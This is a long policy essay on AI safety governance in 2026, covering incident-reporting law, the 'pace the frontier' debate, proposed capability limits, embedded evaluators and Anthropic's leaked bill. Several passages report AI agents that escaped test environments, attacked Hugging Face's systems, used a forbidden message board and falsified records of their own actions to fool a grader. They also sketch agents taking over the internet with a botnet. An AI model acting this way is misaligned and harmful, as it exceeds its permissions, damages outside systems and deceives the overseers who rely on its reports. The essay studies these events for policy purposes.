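According to 凤凰网's summary of the *Times* article, Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their most advanced AIs had escaped test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before the Hugging Face attack became public.

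Google's containment therefore failed in much the same way as its rivals'. But the summary omits the date of the escape, how Google found it, whom the company told and what it stopped, so nobody can fairly say whether Google responded faster or slower than they did. OpenAI received far more criticism partly because its worst incident was more serious and partly because it published a timeline that critics could use, so Google's shorter public record should not count in its favour.

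Hassabis can answer for Google's handling of the escape only up to 5 August, when he stopped running Google DeepMind.

### Which incidents the law would cover

The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, runs from the moment a developer discovers a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027. These deadlines sound strict, but California's definition leaves out nearly everything described above. It covers four kinds of event:

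- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

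Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the last of these could apply. There is a decent argument that it does, because agents falsified records of their own actions, ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking and not deception, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, and that METR found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they meant to deceive people.

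If the law applies, OpenAI's compliance depends on when it discovered the incident. The table shows the number of days to its public announcement on 21 July. That date shows how quickly OpenAI was ready to tell anyone outside the company, although a public announcement is not the same as a report to the state.

| Possible date of discovery | Days to 21 July | Within 15 days? | Within 72 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
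| Late May, when a team saw the message board | About 56 | No | No |
| 27 June, when staff traced the alarm to agents | 24 | No | No |
| 5 July, when staff found that agents had controlled the shared service | 16 | No | No |
| 19 July, when the final alarm sounded | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The deadline for reporting the attack itself most naturally runs from the last date, because a company can't report an attack that hasn't happened. On that reading, OpenAI would have met even New York's deadline. But a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't push a company to look harder for incidents, and the worst delays at both OpenAI and Anthropic came before anyone in charge understood what had happened.

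California's law almost certainly would not cover the false police tip or most of OpenAI's six September cases. New York's law should give similar results, since Governor Hochul's changes brought it close to California's. Anthropic could have waited years to disclose the tip without missing either state's deadline.

OpenAI's own disclosure rule covers many more incidents than the laws do, including minor ones, and OpenAI promises to inform the public as well as an official. However, its deadline of twelve business days is longer than the legal ones. It comes to at least 16 calendar days, one more than California allows for a critical incident and more than five times New York's limit. The rule sets no fixed deadline for complicated cases involving other organisations, such as another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

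## The calls to slow down, September to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. They were asking for the ability to slow down. Anthony Aguirre had said in 2023 that political leaders lacked it. Such tools would restrain the signatories' own employers, and many signatories presumably owned shares in those companies, so they probably risked more by signing than an outsider would.

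In August the blog Noahpinion called the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate about pacing, in its introduction to an article by Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The departure of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then added to the pressure. Berkowitz reported that by the second weekend of September, with congressional elections less than two months away, members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and do something about AI.

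### Amodei's essay of 12 September

That Saturday, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adopted the employees' phrase and called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building its successors. Later evidence supports him. In November OpenAI published its own measurements of how well its models predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that this ability had improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Their calculation doesn't identify the cause, but METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic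 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage, but Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not calculate the odds of this. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

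He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law might forbid it.
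3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two were requests. Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any promise about pacing. He compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

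Embedded evaluators could see much more than METR did on its short visit to OpenAI after the attack. An evaluator who had been there since May, with a duty to report incidents, might have asked why a test was still running after staff saw agents using a forbidden message board. But a company can end an evaluator's access unless the law requires it, so Amodei wanted governments to impose the first step on every company.

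### What Altman and Hassabis agreed to

Altman replied two and a half hours after Amodei published. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the rest of his post, in which he called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised of Anthropic's commitment, "we will do the same."

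He did not say how much slower OpenAI should go, when it should start, or what he would count as slow. He gave no date for admitting the evaluators, saying only that OpenAI would have more to share soon, and he did not mention legislation, limits agreed with rivals, or China. Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI keeps its promise about evaluators, but "pace the frontier" is a belief too vague to check.

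Hassabis replied that evening that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", and added, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct". He did not say which details he meant, whether Google should admit embedded evaluators, or whether it should slow down if others did not. He also did not mention the international bodies he had proposed in 2023.

Berkowitz counted Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, among the four laboratories that endorsed a slower pace that day. This overstates Google's position, because Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory and could not commit it to anything. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap in ability (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei wanted to slow self-improvement most of all, but Google had not promised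 to avoid it, so the announcement broke no commitment. Still, the announcement gave little sign that Google had adopted its chief scientist's view.

### Would a pause have helped in 2023?

Amodei had dismissed a pause in 2023, and in his September essay he explained why he still thought it would have made little sense then. "What would you do with the extra time?" he asked. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. He compared using them to study the risks of advanced AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability.

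The 2023 pause letter did propose that laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, while governments built up the means to regulate AI. Whether Amodei is right depends on how much of that work needed stronger models.

He has a good case when it comes to research into how models go wrong. Anthropic wrote its 2023 safety policy without models that could do most of what it was worried about, and by 2026 it had to rewrite much of the policy because its tests no longer gave clear results. Protocols written during a six-month pause would probably have needed as much rewriting. A pause in 2023 would also have delayed the more instructive models by up to six months, without giving researchers more time to study them once they existed.

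But some precautions don't depend on what a model can do. OpenAI could have written its August 2026 rule about stopping a test after a severe alarm just as easily in 2023. The same is true of a duty to report incidents, an agreement to admit outside evaluators, or a legal exemption allowing rivals to coordinate on safety. Amodei's first two steps consist largely of arrangements like these. He also wrote in September that slowing down would give society more time to deliberate about AI, a reason that would have applied just as well three years earlier.

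His own career also makes the comparison with bacteria look exaggerated. He wrote in November that he had worked on understanding and addressing AI's risks as early as 2016, when AI systems were much weaker than GPT-4, and he presumably thought that work was worth doing.

Six months would have been too short to pass most of the laws proposed in the letter, and a pause might have collapsed once one company ignored it. Still, the timetable Amodei gave governments in 2023 left them almost no time to spare, so they could have used more. His argument shows that a 2023 pause would have done little for technical research, but not that the time would have been wasted.

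### The White House accord

Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's later proposals, that Washington at first called the September plan a hoax. On 29 September, however, the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed. The accord described four layers of control over the most advanced AI but had no legal force, so it was another set of voluntary commitments.

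The accord did improve on the White House commitments of July 2023 in one respect, by envisaging that someone would check on the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access could settle questions that Wang and colleagues could not answer from public evidence, such as how well a company guards its models against theft by insiders.

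The accord could not require a company to give that evaluator access or act on its findings. Bank supervisors have a legal right of access, and banks that ignore them risk penalties. Without such a law, the companies with the most to hide would be the most tempted to limit access, and they could do so without breaking any rule.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei asked for such a law on 30 November, in his second essay on pacing. He suggested five principles for federal legislation, which Parekh summarises. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

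- Companies would have to assess risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside bodies would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days.
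- If a model passed a threshold of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, the company could not train or deploy it.

The biggest change from his June proposal was that the new one covered training and internal use as well as releases. OpenAI never meant to release the experimental model that did most of the hacking in July, so a law that covered only releases would not have applied to it.

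He also largely withdrew his 2025 offer to let a national standard override state laws. He wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it, he wrote, should remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. This offered states more than the Anthropic bill that leaked in October, which would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had promised to rewrite that wording after safety advocates objected.

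The waiting period is the newest of the five ideas. Suppose researchers using today's best model need 120 days to build its successor. When they finish a new model that would speed up their work, they must keep using the old one until the waiting period ends.

| The new model makes research | Next model with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 60 days | 90 days | 105 days |
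| Four times as fast | 30 days | 75 days | 98 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | 66 days | 93 days |

In the first row, the researchers do 90 days of work during the longer wait and finish the remaining 30 days' worth in 15. The wait delays them by 45 days, compared with 81 in the last row. The rule would therefore have fairly little effect on a company whose new model was only modestly useful for research, and a large effect on one whose research was about to speed out of control. It would delay acceleration but not prevent it, since every model eventually becomes available for research.

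The rule would need a workable definition of "significantly more capable". Otherwise a company could avoid the wait by making a large improvement in several small steps. Anthropic has already found it difficult to define a dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy, and a regulator would have to apply one definition to several companies that train their models differently. Anthropic began with a much shorter voluntary wait of 14 days, which Amodei described as an experiment.

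### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI should keep building smarter AI but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on these limits and require safeguards before each step up. The limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

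In May 2023, OpenAI had suggested a yearly limit on the growth of capability without saying how to measure it. This time it had a possible measure, because eight days earlier Pachocki (2026) had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

Suppose a model reads a sentence whose last three words are hidden, then revealed one at a time. Before each word is revealed, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It gives the three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, a kind of average. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so here it is 4. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability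 of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. It is 1.39 for the first model in the example and 0.69 for the second. Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.

OpenAI measured its models on text from its own computer code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the results, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. These differences look small for models so different in ability, which is a reason to set any limit carefully.

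Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's figure on this measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the older rate but only five to six months at the newer one. If the newer rate continued, a limit in that range could start to matter within months, which would leave laboratories little time to negotiate it.

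Publishing these figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because rivals could see how far it had got. Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz thanked the company for publishing the figures and called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

### Kaplan's reply

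On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit for three reasons: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

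Pachocki's measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can improve greatly afterwards, during reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

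The third objection is more worrying than the first, because a company that could not improve its pretraining would have a strong reason to focus on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a grader worked, the kind of behaviour that rewards can encourage. A badly designed limit could therefore make models harder to trust while slowing progress. Lorica also cites a problem from Kaplan's post, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train and then advance quickly when the limit rose. This resembles Hassabis's argument that a pause would let unused computing power build up, except that here the companies would accumulate ideas.

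Companies could game a limit most easily if each chose its own test. OpenAI used its own code, which rivals can't use without its help, and a figure of 0.76 on that code may correspond to a quite different figure on another company's. A shared limit would need a common set of text that no developer had trained on, and someone trustworthy to keep it secret.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests how much a limit on loss would slow progress. It studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and companies under such a limit would try harder to improve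 models by other means.

Halving the speed would still help, because a company that took two years to make one year's progress would have gained one of the extra years that Amodei wanted. Pachocki had also proposed combining loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's objections apply mostly to limits based on loss alone. Kaplan's post also contains an argument against returning to limits on computing power. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders usually overestimated the figure.

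Neither company said what evidence of safety a laboratory would need before passing a limit. As Kaplan described OpenAI's idea, each laboratory would individually promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor models had reached some milestone. If each laboratory also judged for itself whether it had reached the milestone, the arrangement would repeat the main weakness of the 2023 safety policies.

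### Who gains from a slower race

David Sacks had called the September plan a possible bid for regulatory capture, and he used the same phrase for the November one, Axios reported. Limiting the pace of AI development can help the company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but concludes instead that governments should set the pace and the industry should not police itself.

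The November principles partly meet that demand, since the government could block training as well as release. They would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small new company would be exempt until it caught up. Once it did, however, it would face a waiting period and capability thresholds that the leaders had not faced on their way there. Altman's and Hassabis's support is some evidence against the charge, because a company that is behind has less to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position.

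The companies may also have a simpler, commercial motive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. If slowing down saves money that investors no longer want spent, a company gives up less by doing it, and its willingness is weaker evidence of how seriously it takes the danger. Pacing could still be a good policy even if the motive is commercial.

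American antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a court could treat an agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release weaker models as such a restriction. The companies may, however, lawfully ask Congress for a rule that binds them all. Antitrust law is one reason Amodei's second step requires government help, and perhaps why Pachocki described limits that each laboratory would adopt individually. But it does not stop a single company from slowing down, so it is not a reason to refuse Sacks's dare.

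### Critics who want more

Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported growing criticism of Anthropic from people in AI safety it had once considered its closest allies.

Amodei defends Anthropic by appealing to what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that when the company builds carefully and still succeeds, good practices become attractive to job candidates and customers, and rivals copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this is a poor trade, because rivals are copying Anthropic's race to superintelligence as well as its precautions, which he considers "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful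 engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small.

Mowshowitz nonetheless agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, and about the need to restrain China in other ways. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to control AI much smarter than people. If good engineering is enough, 60 or 90 days between generations could be very useful, but if nobody knows how to control such AI, the wait would only postpone the problem.

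### China and a global pause

Amodei wrote in September that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". According to Parekh, Amodei said in November that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months.

This limit is a problem for Amodei's own plan. He had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of six to twelve months does not allow that much time. Democracies could gain that time only by extending their lead or by persuading China to slow down too, and Amodei wants to do both. He supports tighter export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz names three bills in Congress that he backs for this purpose. Amodei also wants safety talks with China. These aims may conflict, because a government that is trying to keep China behind will find it harder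 to persuade China to trust a joint limit. Jensen Huang rejected the September plan, though as head of the chipmaker Nvidia he had a financial interest in selling chips.

In early December Amodei said that neither Anthropic nor the United States should pause alone, but that he would support a verifiable global pause. A few days earlier he had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two statements are compatible if he opposes a pause mainly because it would not cover everyone. But he had also argued against pausing because of AI's benefits, and a global pause would delay those just as much.

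His December position is closer to the 2023 letter than he has acknowledged. The letter also asked for a verifiable pause covering all the key actors, and Hassabis's question about who would monitor one in China was still largely unanswered. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments in an emergency, but each side decides what to report. To verify a pause, each country would need some way to check the other's data centres, or at least to know how much computing power the other was using for training.

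## What the companies did after calling for a slowdown

Each of the three companies could give outsiders access or hold back a model without a deal with China or an act of Congress. In the twelve weeks after 12 September, Anthropic did the most to slow itself down, but it also sold shares for a record sum and circulated a draft law much weaker than the laws Amodei was calling for. OpenAI shelved a finished model and dismissed three safety researchers. Google made no company promise to slow down that its conduct could be measured against.

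### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei made one firm commitment in September, to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Until then, Anthropic had given evaluators less access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it could query the model for ten business days but otherwise relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then edit.

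Anthropic announced a new arrangement with independent evaluators on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It had begun talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

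Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can demand redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. This control over redactions matters because METR's influence depends almost entirely on what it can tell the public. As Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no government penalties behind it.

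Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily in the first round. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could work against a slowdown. METR could still give its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to accept a summary on trust.

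METR did publicly disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Constantin reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

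Anthropic's remaining promises to delay appear to depend on this threshold. But they apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful, and neither is likely in a race where Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can therefore reach the danger level it defined without having to delay anything.

SE Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be a real check on Anthropic because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its employees had "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. Ties that close would probably disqualify a financial auditor. METR's willingness to question Anthropic's threshold is some evidence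 that it can be independent anyway, but only a law can give it authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Access does not guarantee a good evaluation either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need the right expertise and consistent methods, or nobody can compare their results. She also warned that testing a model without its surrounding software can mislead, because better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

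Anthropic has partly kept its promise so far. It quickly gave METR real access, within five weeks. But Amodei also said evaluators would report incidents and check that the company followed its safety commitments. METR's November publications were about research speed, so they don't show whether METR could tell the public about another incident like the false police tip.

### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

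On 30 November Amodei announced several steps Anthropic would take without waiting for legislation. Each time it finished training a model more capable than any before it, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh notes that staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei described his voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

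Amodei was asking Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap shows the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors as well as to be safe, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

The wait delays progress by less than 14 days per model, because researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose again that they need 120 days to build a successor with the old model, and that the new one makes them twice as fast. Without a wait, they would finish in 60 days. With the wait, they do 14 days of work at the old speed and the remaining 106 days' worth in 53, so they finish in 67 days, a week later. If the new model made them ten times as fast, the delay would be nearly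 13 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of such a rule over the whole period in which AI takes over its own development. His figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
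| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland called the shorter wait "non-negligible" and thought it was useful practice, though his group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. Olle Häggström (2026) was much more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest, so waits of 14 days each would total at most 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

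The wait also might not delay Anthropic at all. Its staff need time to test a new model before the whole company starts using it, and if that already takes two weeks, the rule changes nothing. Amodei did not say how long it usually takes. The promise is not yet tested, and an embedded evaluator would be well placed to check it.

Anthropic also put off pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment were not good enough by then. "A six-week delay is very substantial," he wrote, given how close the American companies are to one another.

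In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both men may be right, because six weeks is a long time to give a rival, but Anthropic's researchers will keep finding better methods while they wait. The run that starts in January should therefore produce a better model than one started in November would have.

Anthropic's reassignment of staff may be the more important change. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a somewhat worrying number, but did not say how serious they were. But by moving capability researchers to safety,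 the company is doing what Amodei asked the industry to do in September, which was to let risk prevention catch up.

### Releases, computing deals and the share sale

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models. The pause lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, and has delayed some launches. It costs Anthropic sales but does less to address the danger that worried Amodei most, since a model can speed up AI research inside the company without being released to customers. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which addresses that danger more directly.

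In September, Karpf noted that Amodei was evidently not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. That day, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Amodei had signed the nonprofit's extinction statement in 2023.

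Amodei had never promised to delay the listing, and the way the founders hold their votes prevents the new shareholders from ordering the company to speed up. The worry is that a long pause would cut the revenue a company needs to pay for the enormous amounts of computing power it has committed to buy, even if no shareholder complained. Anthropic's safety policy no longer includes its 2023 promise to make sure the company could afford a long pause.

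Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on 30 November, after the company's announcement that month. They had sold for $83 in the offering and dipped below that the week before. If investors like a delay, it is less of a sacrifice and weaker evidence of what Amodei believes. But one morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors like. Some may have bought because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted.

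### The leaked bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table compares the draft's terms, as Stanciuc describes them, with the proposals Amodei published before and after the leak.

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's proposal, June | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | A government agency, or private bodies with government authorisation and inspection | Government agencies or organisations that they license |
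| How the government can block a model | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | It can block a release if tests show unacceptable risks | It can block releases and internal training through a defined administrative process |
| Dangers that justify blocking | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Those three, and automated AI research that makes them worse | Any unacceptable risk to the public |
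| State laws | Overrides those on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Stand unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | Mostly stand, with federal law as a minimum |

The court requirement would have changed Amodei's plan the most. The government would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California uses the same thresholds to define a catastrophic risk, but it requires developers to plan for such a risk even if no one has shown that it is imminent. A test can show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it can rarely show that someone is about to make one. The government could therefore have had the alarming test result that Amodei described in June and still have lost in court. No other agency or official could have suspended the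 model.

The lack of a licence would have weakened the tests. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft barred companies from tying an evaluator's fee to the result, and it required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These rules are useful, but they wouldn't have stopped a company from choosing an evaluator that rarely found problems.

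Amodei's June proposal came with a statement that preemption of state laws should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. The draft left child safety and civil rights laws alone, but it would have overridden state rules on outside evaluation. That would probably have included the Illinois audits that Anthropic had testified for and the Massachusetts evaluations it had praised as the strongest AI legislation in the country. The draft would probably also have overridden much of California's SB 53.

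Critics mainly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim wrote in *Transformer* that Anthropic's draft was weaker on evaluators and would make it much harder to block a model. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it might be no better than passing no bill, because it would displace so much state law.

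Involving a judge has some merit, because an administration could use the power to block a model to punish a company it disliked, and Anthropic had already clashed with the US Department of War. In June Amodei had wanted safeguards against political favouritism, and in November he still wanted a process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But a court could check whether an agency had followed the evidence without also requiring proof that disaster was imminent.

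Within days, Anthropic told legislators that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the text. Imprecise wording did not explain the court requirement or the missing licences. In early December, Amodei said in posts on X that the preemption text had been too broad and that he had not read it.

If so, Amodei probably didn't knowingly seek one thing in private while asking for another in public. That is still a poor excuse, because preemption was among the most contested questions in AI policy, he had published an article about it in 2025, and his company had put its position in writing four months before the leak. He also runs Anthropic, so he can't say, as Hassabis can about Google, that other people run its lobbying. Whatever he had read, his company was privately asking Congress for less than he had asked for in public, and his public position prevailed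 only after the leak.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin then made a broader case against Anthropic, and Amodei replied publicly and at length. The first two columns of the table follow Mowshowitz's account of the exchange. The third shows how each item relates to anything Anthropic had promised.

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer | Bearing on a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business | None |
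| 2. It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business | Perhaps on its old promise to be able to afford a pause |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | Ordinary business | None, but in tension with his call to slow down |
| 4. It spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business | None, but in the same tension |
| 5. Version 3 of its safety policy dropped the promise to stop unilaterally | Necessary for flexibility | Direct: Anthropic openly revised a promise |
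| 6. It wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on internal use | Necessary for flexibility | Indirect: it limits which promises a regulator can enforce |
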